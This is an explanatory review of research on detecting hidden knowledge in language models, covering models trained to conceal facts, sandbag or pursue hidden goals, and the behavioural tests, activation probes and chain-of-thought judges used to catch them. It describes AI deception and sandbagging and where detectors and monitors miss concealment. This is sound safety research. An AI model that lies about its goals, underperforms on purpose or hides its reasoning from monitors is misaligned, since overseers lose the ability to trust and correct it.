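# Combining weak detectors of hidden knowledge in language models

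## What is hidden model knowledge, and what would count as robust evidence of it?

Hidden knowledge in a language model is information that the model holds and can use but does not report when asked. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives a simple example, a model that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained to assume that every user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks for a French translation of two English sentences that don't indicate the speaker's gender, the French has to indicate it, and the model uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When a user asks directly whether it believes they are male or female, the model replies that it has no information about this. In the reasoning it writes before that reply, it notes that it does know and that it should deny it.

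The design goes back to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). They made their version by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The examples were 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health, where a good answer depends on the user's gender, paired with replies that always fitted the same gender. No example stated the gender, so the model had to infer it, and further examples taught it to deny knowing it. To check that the model had learned the gender, they asked it two-choice questions whose right answer depended on gender. It did about as well as an ordinary model that had the gender in its prompt.

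Some researchers use the term "hidden knowledge" more broadly, for any knowledge a model fails to express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) paired correct answers to a question with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a score taken from the model ranks the correct answer higher. They define knowledge as hidden when a score computed from the model's internal state ranks the answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities. Across three models and about 1,700 factual questions, the internal score gave a measure of knowledge that was on average 40% higher in relative terms. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. These models had not been trained to hide anything, and the knowledge just failed to reach the output, so there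 is no reason to expect a detector of concealment to respond to it.

### Four states behind the same answer

A model that gives a false or evasive answer can be in any of four states. Most of the examples below come from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), an analysis by researchers at Google DeepMind.

- The model knows and conceals. The gender model is a candidate, since its grammar and its reasoning both contradict its denial.
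- The model does not know. If its training data end in one year, it will get events of the next year wrong, and it has nothing to conceal.
- The model sincerely believes something false. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in the standing instructions that precede a conversation (the system prompt), that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept to this under most questioning, and they took the prompt to have changed what the model believed about itself. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.
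- The model gives a trained reflex with no belief behind it. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues compare such behaviour to an opossum playing dead: it misleads, but nothing suggests an attempt to make anyone believe anything.

A lie detector needs a gap between what a model believes and what it asserts, and only a model that conceals has that gap. If an experimenter labels a reflexive answer as a lie, a detector that correctly does not flag it will appear to have failed.

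Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) may have met this problem in *Telling FIBS*, with a model trained to sandbag, that is, to perform below its true ability on an evaluation. The model answers maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. A classifier that read the internal states of several models did well on most of them but caught only 5% of this model's false denials. It separated false denials from honest ones much better when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, without such an example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. That is plausible, but it would also mean that the missed denials don't count as a failure of their detector. Cooney and colleagues, who built the model, had found that their maths sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar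 maths questions.

Another model from *Telling FIBS* shows that the wording of a denial can reveal little about whether it is a lie. The model's system prompt marks each customer as "enterprise" or "free". The model steers enterprise customers' questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional supplier, but behaves normally with free customers. It denies any such goal to both groups, so the same denial is a lie only to enterprise customers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 2% of honest answers, the classifier flagged 94% of denials to enterprise customers and 2% of denials to free ones.

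All of this depends on what "believes" means. Hollinsworth and colleagues say a model believes a statement if any one of three criteria holds. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a database query. The model may assert the statement once the experimenter removes a pressure to deny it. Or the model may have done well in training where success required taking the statement as true. The gender model meets this last criterion.

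Role-play is hard to fit into any such definition. A model playing a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is round, and the character believes that denial. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this as lying, because they compare a statement with what the model consistently says as its default assistant self when it has no incentive to lie. They do this for a practical reason, since the user receives the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. Hollinsworth and colleagues lean the other way, suggesting that the free-tier persona in Bird Labs "believes" it has no hidden goal. Smith and colleagues hold that we may attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour, and they warn that the beliefs of language models shift with context far more than those of people or animals. Whether an answer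 should be labelled "concealing" therefore always depends on the context in which the model gave it.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Before these experiments, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, set out the worry that a model may represent the truth while its output misleads. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model must represent the tampering, even though the footage looks fine. One remedy is to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the model's internal state, using easy cases in which people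 know what happened. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model represents about the vault, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both would do equally well in training, but the human simulator would give wrong answers when the tampering is good enough to fool people. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

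Christiano and colleagues also considered adding more cameras and sensors that monitor one another. They thought this was sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the sensors. Even if the approach worked, it would be because particular systems happened to be favorable, and ARC wanted methods that work in the worst case. The same objections apply to using a set of weak detectors on a language model.

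*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) applies the problem to language models and sets a lower standard. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly for "Alice". Classifiers trained only on the models' internal states in Alice's cases could still recover much of the truth in Bob's. Mallen and colleagues remark that such a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources of information, as long as its errors are decorrelated from theirs, meaning that they do not tend to occur in the same cases. The argument for combining detectors depends on this condition.

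### Measuring a detector

Detectors of hidden knowledge come in three kinds. A behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including the probabilities it assigns to possible words. An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations, the arrays of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The third kind uses the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Usually a second language model, called a judge, scores this transcript for deception. Researchers calibrate all three kinds on constructed ground truth, which means they build the concealment into a model themselves and so know which answers conceal something.

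Each detector produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Suppose that a detector examines 200 cases, half of them concealing, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model conceals (100 cases) | 40 | 60 |
| Model is honest (100 cases) | 2 | 98 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of concealing cases that the detector flags, here 0.40. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags by mistake, here 0.02, which leaves a true negative rate of 0.98. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, here 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. It weights the two rates equally, so it doesn't change with how common concealment is. But when concealment is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If only 100 of 10,000 cases involve concealment, the same detector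 raises 40 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen concealing case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies at a strict threshold. On eight models with hidden goals, the main probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.91, but it caught a median of only 40% of the lies when the threshold allowed at most 2% false positives (the rate in the table above). The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a model that secretly promotes itself and caught 17% of the lies, but on the model that assumes a female user, it reached 0.81 and caught 48%. Detection at a strict threshold depends on how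 many lies score above nearly all the honest answers, which AUROC measures poorly because it averages over all pairs.

A threshold that works in one setting can also fail in another. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary, harmless replies. On their models with trained secrets, one probe then had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, close to chance, although its AUROC was 0.75. The probe's scores still separated lies from other answers to some extent, but the threshold was poorly placed for these models.

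### The weak hope and the strong hope

How good a detector has to be depends on its use, and Cooney and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one useful auditing tool among several. A moderate signal is enough, and the detector may even respond to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is honest. Their example is a claim that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

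One reason to aim for the weak hope is that auditors ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and even a perfect lie detector would then find nothing. But the most dangerous behaviour may require a model to know its own goal and pursue it coherently across many conversations. A single harmful action can look like a one-off mistake, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would suggest that a repeat is much more likely. Cooney and colleagues concentrate on the strong hope for this reason.

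The strong hope is demanding because it depends on the cases that a detector misses. In the table above, 158 cases go unflagged and 60 of them involve concealment, so someone who declared every unflagged case honest would be right 62% of the time. For that person to be right 95% of the time, with the same two false alarms, the detector could miss at most five of the 100 cases of concealment. Reaching 95% would be easier if concealment were rarer, but nobody knows how common it is in the models that cause most concern.

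No one has confirmed examples of a highly capable model that lies strategically to protect a goal it acquired in training. Robust evidence would have to hold up on such models, but every error rate comes from models that researchers built or prompted to lie. Showing that a test model carries out the hidden behaviour may be enough for the weak hope, but the strong hope requires experimenters to show that the model holds the belief it denies.

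In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues judged the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak hope plausible. The probes in *Telling FIBS*, which appeared in October, do better on several of the same models, but they typically miss more than half of the lies at a 2% false positive rate, so they do not overturn that judgement. Both verdicts concern individual detectors. Each detector is weak, meaning that it beats chance but errs too often to settle a case alone. The question is which of the two standards a combination of them can meet.

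## How does each kind of detector work, and where does it fail?

Whether detectors err on different cases depends on what each one reads and on what it assumes about a model that conceals.

### Behavioural tests

A worker who pretends to be bad at a job must decide each time where to go wrong, and those decisions may not match when the same task comes back in a slightly different form. A worker with a real weakness tends to stumble in the same places. *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) uses this comparison to explain Cross-Context Consistency, or C³, a sandbagging test from Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues. Its simplest version has four steps:

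1. Ask the model the same question in several paraphrases.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Compute the cosine distance between the embeddings. For embeddings *a* and *b* it is 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they diverge.
4. Average the distances. A high average counts as evidence of sandbagging.

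The test needs no examples of sandbagging and no access to the model's internals. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin and colleagues report that it has 67% recall at a 5% false positive rate.

C³ will probably miss a model whose pretence follows a fixed rule. For example, researchers have trained sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, and a good imitation would copy the weaker model's stable mistakes. C³ would also struggle to catch the model that denies knowing the user's gender, because that model can give much the same denial to every wording of the question. C³ is likely to wrongly flag honest models whose answers change with the wording, as they may when a model is guessing.

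A tester can vary the apparent setting instead of the wording. *Playing Dumb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes biosecurity questions that each have a formal version, which looks like part of an evaluation, and a casual version, which looks like it came from an ordinary user. When system prompts told leading models to sandbag, accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two versions. The method works only if the model treats the casual version as real use. A model that underperforms everywhere, or that recognises both versions as tests, would show no gap.

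Tests that compare texts can also pick up the wrong difference. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings of deceptive and honest text. Recall was 89% when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when both kinds of text came from the same model. The classifiers had learned to recognise which model wrote a text and could even tell one model's honest answers from another's.

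A second approach is to question the model after the suspect answer. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does this with a fixed list of 50 yes/no questions unrelated to the possible lie. After a model names New York City as the capital of France, for example, the tester asks each question and records the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A logistic classifier multiplies each of the 50 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the earlier answer was a lie. On lies that a model told in pursuit of a goal, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.76.

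Cooney and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and compared it with other detectors on a test set they call Varied Deception. It contains about 5,000 answers that models gave to trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The classifier's median balanced accuracy was 0.81. But when they gave an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt, the classifier scored 0.51, so it failed on this kind of secret even when the model had not been fine-tuned.

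One possible explanation is that the classifier partly detects the instruction to lie. That instruction is still in the conversation when the model answers the 50 questions in the training examples, so it could affect the answers directly. The gender prompt requires a denial on one subject and normal behaviour otherwise, so it may have little effect on unrelated questions. The method also works only if the model answers yes or no without reasoning first, so Cooney and colleagues could not use it on models whose reasoning they could not switch off.

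The most direct follow-up is to ask the model whether it told the truth. Researchers at Anthropic found that asking models to classify their own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the test included lies the models had been fine-tuned to tell. They found it hard to improve much on this. In other work at Anthropic, researchers fine-tuned models to answer "did you lie?" about lies the same models had produced in 12 settings. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but it was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Larger models without this training often did better.

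Self-reports fail in both directions, because a model that is hiding something can deny having lied, and an honest model can confess to something it never did. Cooney and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 160 questions about four hidden behaviours it did not have, such as inventing citations, and it confessed 31 times. Qwen 3.6 27B confessed four times to the same questions. Because false alarm rates can differ this much between models, they need to be measured separately for each one.

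The tester can also give the transcript to a judge, without using the subject model any further. Cooney and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge. It saw the whole conversation except the system prompt, which might have contained the instruction to lie, and rated from 0 to 10 its confidence that the subject model was lying. A rating of 8 or more counted as a detection. Cooney and colleagues chose this threshold by judgement, without tuning it on data.

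The judge does poorly when it sees only the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 on the four subject models that write no separate reasoning before they answer, Llama 3.3 70B and three from Google's older Gemma series. It could presumably recognise many of the wrong answers to trivia questions, but it couldn't tell from the answer alone whether one was a lie or an honest mistake. Model size doesn't explain the failure, because the judge scored 0.85 and 0.87 on two Qwen models that have only 4 and 8 billion parameters but do reason in writing.

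Judges also tend to treat wrong answers as suspicious. Lin and colleagues examined trusted monitoring, in which a trusted model reads the output of an untrusted one, and found a correlation of −0.66 between the monitor's suspicion and the correctness of the answer. This is a serious fault in a sandbagging test, where the most important honest cases are models that get questions wrong because they don't know the answer.

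### Activation probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer represents each token as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. A linear probe assumes that these vectors differ between honest and deceptive text along one direction. The best-known example comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Later researchers call it the Apollo probe, after Apollo Research, the organisation behind it. It works as follows:

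1. Take a set of simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Present each as the model's own reply, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
2. Cut off the last five tokens of each statement. The text then stops before the fact is complete, so the probe can't learn merely to recognise true and false statements.
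3. Record the activations at one layer and find a direction that separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones.
4. Score a new reply by measuring how far each token's activations lie along that direction, and average over the tokens.
5. Set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary, harmless replies exceed it.

For step 3, the simplest choice is a difference-of-means probe. If *x* is an activation vector, the direction *w* and the score *s* are

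*w* = (mean of *x* over deceptive examples) − (mean of *x* over honest examples)

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 4) for deceptive examples and (1, 4) for honest ones. Then *w* is (2, 0). A new token at (2.5, 7) scores 5, and one at (1, 7) scores 2. The second number in each activation doesn't affect the score, because its average is the same for deceptive and honest examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead used logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best separate individual examples, but the score is still a weighted sum.

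Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by repeating what looks like an error in the released code. The threshold should be set from the scores of whole replies, because that is what the probe scores in use. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless replies and took their 99th percentile, which gives long replies more weight and doesn't hold the false positive rate per reply at 1%. With the correct calculation, the true positive rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The whole loss came from the stricter threshold, since the probe's direction had not changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using another layer, could greatly alter the true positive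 rate.

On Varied Deception, the corrected probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 across 32 models, ranging from 0.64 to 0.95. It typically raises false alarms on replies that are invented but not deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play. A probe trained on "pretend you are a deceptive person" could easily learn something about pretending, or about the difference between recalling facts and making things up.

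#### One probe does not cover every type of deception

To find out which training choice matters most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, factual statements, layer and tokens. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other single factor accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%. The probe's performance therefore depends mainly on the instructions in the two prompts, and hardly at all on which facts the model recites.

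They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 specific types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original Apollo prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, selected on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the specialised probes for each dataset gave 0.797.

The gains varied widely between datasets. On explicitly prompted lies, the original probe already reached an AUROC of 0.984, and specialisation added almost nothing. On a dataset where models contradict known facts under pressure, the original probe scored 0.374, meaning it ranked honest replies above deceptive ones more often than not. A probe specialised for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. For sandbagging, the specialised probe raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657, which is still weak.

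The figure of 0.797 is an upper estimate, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner after seeing its score on the test data. With many probes to choose from, some will do well on a given dataset by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible when the type of deception is known beforehand, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have that information. Running all 16 specialised probes at once would avoid the choice, but if each flagged 1% of honest replies, together they could flag as many as 16%.

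More varied training examples do not reliably solve the problem either. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied prompt pairs from Natarajan's group, and its median balanced accuracy on Varied Deception fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

Probes trained and tested on examples from the same dataset did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest replies from deceptive ones in each dataset. But some of that information may be specific to how the dataset was written, and a probe like this can't be trained for a kind of lie that nobody has yet collected examples of.

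#### Probing the answer to "did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues developed another probe, which reads a model's activations while it answers a question about its own honesty. To train the probe, they ask a model which country a famous city is in, keeping only questions whose answers the model knows. The system prompt tells the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They then ask, "did you lie in the last message?", and record the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. They discard cases in which an honest model says it lied.

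The training set includes both confessed and denied lies so that the probe cannot simply copy the model's answer. The model answers "no" both when it was honest and when it denies a lie, so the probe has to find a difference in the activations. The method assumes that the question makes the model represent whether it lied, even when it then denies lying.

On Varied Deception, the follow-up probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.82, close to the Apollo probe's 0.84, but the two probes did well on different models. On Gemma 4 31B, the Apollo probe scored 0.95 and the follow-up probe 0.68. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the Apollo probe scored 0.84 and the follow-up probe 0.88. Asking whether the answer was honest or truthful, instead of whether it was a lie, lowered the follow-up probe's median to 0.79. On the prompted gender secret, the follow-up probe scored 0.85 and the Apollo probe 0.5, but the follow-up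 probe lost much of its advantage on models that had learned their secrets through training.

This probe will miss falsehoods that the model does not represent as lies. If a model has been trained to give a wrong answer automatically, or has sincerely adopted a role, asking whether it lied may produce nothing unusual. The probe may also give false alarms on models that tend to falsely confess to lying, since the training set leaves out those cases.

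#### Looking for the hidden answer among decoys

A probe can also target the hidden fact itself. In a forensic procedure called the Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. If the weapon was a hammer, and the police have not made this public, someone who recognises it should react more strongly to "hammer" than to "rope" or "knife". An innocent person has no reason to react more strongly to any one of the three.

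Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applied this design to multiple-choice questions. The paper is a September preprint by a single author at a company, StackOne Technologies. The method records a model's activations at the last token of each answer option. It begins with questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to conceal, and computes

*w* = average over questions of (*x* for the correct option − mean of *x* for the decoys)

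For a new question, each option's score is *w* · *x*, and the highest-scoring option is taken to be the one the model recognises. This is again a difference of means, but it compares options of the same question, so anything they share, such as the subject or the wording of the question, cancels out.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to answer contrary to what they knew. The probe picked the correct option out of four with a balanced accuracy between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it scored between 0.28 and 0.40. It scored 0.85 on a model that Dingeto had trained to sandbag, 0.93 on another group's model that performs properly only when given a password, and 0.90 on a model that had undergone circuit-breaking, a safety treatment that disrupts a model's processing of harmful requests.

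The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for every form of concealment tested, but omits a lower result in the main text. On a model that Dingeto trained to imitate a weaker one, the probe reached only 0.63 on the concealed questions (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.74), though this is well above the 0.34 for unknown questions. Dingeto describes this model as the more naturalistic of the two he trained, so the lower result may be the more relevant one.

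All these figures measure how well the probe finds the right answer when the model is known to conceal it. An auditor has to decide whether a wrong answer reflects concealment or ignorance. To do this, Dingeto subtracts the chosen option's score from the highest score of any option. A large difference means the model recognised one answer and gave another. On the first trained sandbagger, this measure separated concealed from unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.718, although the same direction picked out the concealed answer 82% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that some option always scores highest, even when the model doesn't know the answer, and that option will often differ from the one the model chose. On the password-locked and circuit-broken models, a version using several layers reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.85.

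Dingeto checked whether the probe merely read the model's output. With two options, a probe can find the right answer this way, because it is always the one that a lying model did not give. One such probe scored 0.985 but fell to chance when he trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, while the decoy method still worked. He also added the direction *w* to the activations of a wrong option, which made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore has some influence on the model's answers, though most of these attempts failed.

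Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs no honest comparison model and no outside collection of true statements. It needs some questions with known answers, although ten were enough for an accuracy of 0.82. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the training that may have taught it to conceal, if it is to flag concealment. Outside developers rarely have such a copy, and one may not exist if the concealment arose gradually.

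The method also needs the true answer to be among the candidates. For free-form questions, Dingeto collected candidates by sampling the model's own answers under different conditions, which gave an AUROC of 0.776 on a model trained to sandbag. This works for trivia, but an auditor who suspects a hidden goal may not know which candidates to list. A low score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. After unlearning, a type of training meant to remove knowledge, the probe's accuracy on one model fell from 0.85 to 0.39, about the level for unknown questions, but Dingeto notes that light fine-tuning can sometimes bring such knowledge back. A model trained against the probe can also defeat it.

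### Reading the chain of thought

A judge that reads the model's written reasoning as well as its answer can look for places where the model states the fact it will later deny, or plans what to say instead, as the gender model does. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on prompted lies, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.90 on 24 of 32 models, and 0.98 on several of the most capable. Those models were not told to hide their intentions in their reasoning, so the figures apply to models that reason openly.

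However, a model can use knowledge without writing it down. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) studied when models need written reasoning to combine two facts. Four models, including GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models could recall each fact directly. When asked which city Russ's spouse was born in, they did well if they could reason in writing, but no better than chance if they could not.

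Layers run in a fixed order, so a model that answers at once has to identify Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tried storing facts about marriages in the lower layers and facts about birthplaces in higher ones, but the models still failed. Rewarding a model for representing the spouse internally did not help either.

This limit is not general, so a judge cannot count on seeing most reasoning that combines facts. The same models combined two facts without writing out their reasoning when both had appeared in the same training document or prompt. They could also combine one new fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues could not say how this ability changes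 with model size, and their models are now well behind the best.

The easiest task in the experiment, recalling a single fact, is the most relevant to hidden knowledge. It took no written reasoning, and denying a fact may take little more than recalling it and following a habit. The gender model writes down its secret because Cooney and colleagues trained it on transcripts in which the reasoning did so. Taylor, Black and colleagues showed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that models can also sandbag with no sign of it in their reasoning or outputs. A judge is more likely to catch concealment that takes work, such as inventing a plausible mistake in a long calculation.

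Even then, the judge may not notice. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes preliminary work on models instructed to sandbag. The judge seemed to do worse as tasks became harder, while activation probes kept performing well. Honest models are likely to make more mistakes on hard tasks, which may make deliberate mistakes harder to spot.

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks that require extracting information from a model's reasoning or conversation. To test more directly what a judge misses, they compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge with several trained classifiers. Some classifiers were activation probes, and another used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-count classifier beat the best version of the judge.

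One task was to predict from a partial chain of thought whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues found the true answer by having Qwen continue from the same point 50 times, and kept only cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. Qwen stopped in half of these cases, but the judge predicted that it would stop in at least 93% of them when its examples or threshold came from other kinds of text. Every type of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 under the same conditions.

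These results don't show that probes generally beat judges. Ivanova and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 falls short, and the probes and word counts had training data for each task, while the judge had at most a handful of examples. Three of the tasks involve predicting what a model will do next, such as whether it will stop reasoning, and others involve detecting the effect of an intervention on the model, so success on them may not carry over to detecting concealment. The word counts are still informative because they use the same text as the judge. When they beat the judge, the text contained evidence that the judge failed to use, whereas the evidence may be missing from the text when only an activation probe beats the judge.

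A judge can therefore miss concealment because the reasoning contains no trace of it, or because the judge misreads the trace. A better judge would help only with the second problem. The table compares these errors with those of the other detectors. Some entries are inferences from how a method works, since few studies sort a detector's errors by cause.

| Detector | What it reads | What it assumes | What produces misses | What produces false alarms |
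|---|---|---|---|---|
| C³ | Answers to paraphrases of one question | Pretended weakness is less consistent than real weakness | Pretence that follows a fixed rule; uniform denials | Honest answers that change with the wording |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Yes/no probabilities on 50 follow-up questions | Lying changes answers on other subjects | Secrets that affect only one subject | Harmless instructions that shift the same probabilities |
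| Self-report | The model's answer to "did you lie?" | The model knows that it lied and will admit it | Continued denial | False confessions |
| Apollo probe | Activations averaged over a reply | Different types of deception share one direction | Types of deception unlike the training prompts | Fiction and role-play |
| Follow-up-question probe | Activations at the yes/no answer to "did you lie?" | The question makes the model represent its own lie | Reflexes and sincerely adopted roles | Honest models that are prone to confess |
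| Concealed-information probe | Activations at each candidate answer | A model represents an answer it recognises differently from decoys | A true answer missing from the candidates | Unknown questions on which some option scores high by chance |
| Chain-of-thought judge | The written reasoning and the answer | The model writes down the knowledge it uses | Recall that leaves no written trace; signs that the judge overlooks | Honest mistakes that look deliberate |

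## How can experimenters know what a model really knows?

Every detector needs labelled cases for training or testing. These are answers that someone has already sorted into concealing and honest. A probe learns from them. A judge can work without them, but experimenters need them to measure how often it errs. To label an answer, the experimenter has to know what the model believed when it answered. Comparing the answer with the facts is not enough, because the model may be mistaken.

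Researchers build models to supply such cases and call these models "model organisms," after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. How reliable the labels are depends on how the model was made.

### Models that err on cue

Mallen and colleagues built an early example in 2023, a group of "quirky" models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight base models on each, producing 96 models. Bob's answers follow a rule. In the addition set, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

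The experimenters know that a quirky model can answer correctly, because it does so for Alice. To measure how well probes trained on Alice's prompts recovered the correct answers in Bob's, they computed

share of gap recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. In the hardest version, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about 75% of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead of the correct ones.

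These results show that knowledge can remain in a model's activations when its output doesn't match it, but they don't show that the model conceals anything. Some of the prompts are questions about whether Bob *thinks* a certain city is a regional capital, and a model that follows Bob's rule answers them correctly.

Password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model, come closer to sandbagging. The experimenter can confirm the hidden ability by supplying the password, which gives about the strongest evidence of ability possible. But this doesn't show whether the model is aware that it is underperforming. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found that the builders of password-locked models had checked only their behaviour. Taylor and colleagues wrote that the models of this kind in their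 auditing game "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Smith and colleagues also suspect that such models act by reflex.

Someone without the password has to draw the ability out another way. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a sturdier kind made by circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, but steering, which alters the model's activations as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the sturdier models could do. But training on the right answers can teach a model something it did not know, which makes fine-tuning less reliable as a source of labels. Cooney and colleagues warn that any training meant to undo concealment must avoid data that could put the belief back.

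### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues built two kinds of secret-keeping model besides the one that assumes the user's gender. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The word never appears in its training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints. The other receives an instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. It follows the instruction but refuses to reveal it.

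Cywiński and colleagues tested whether the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the knowledge. They asked the first model to hint at a word of its choice and checked whether it kept choosing the secret one. They gave the second model encoded instructions that were not in its training data. Both models did far better than their base models, and about as well as a base model that had the secret in its prompt.

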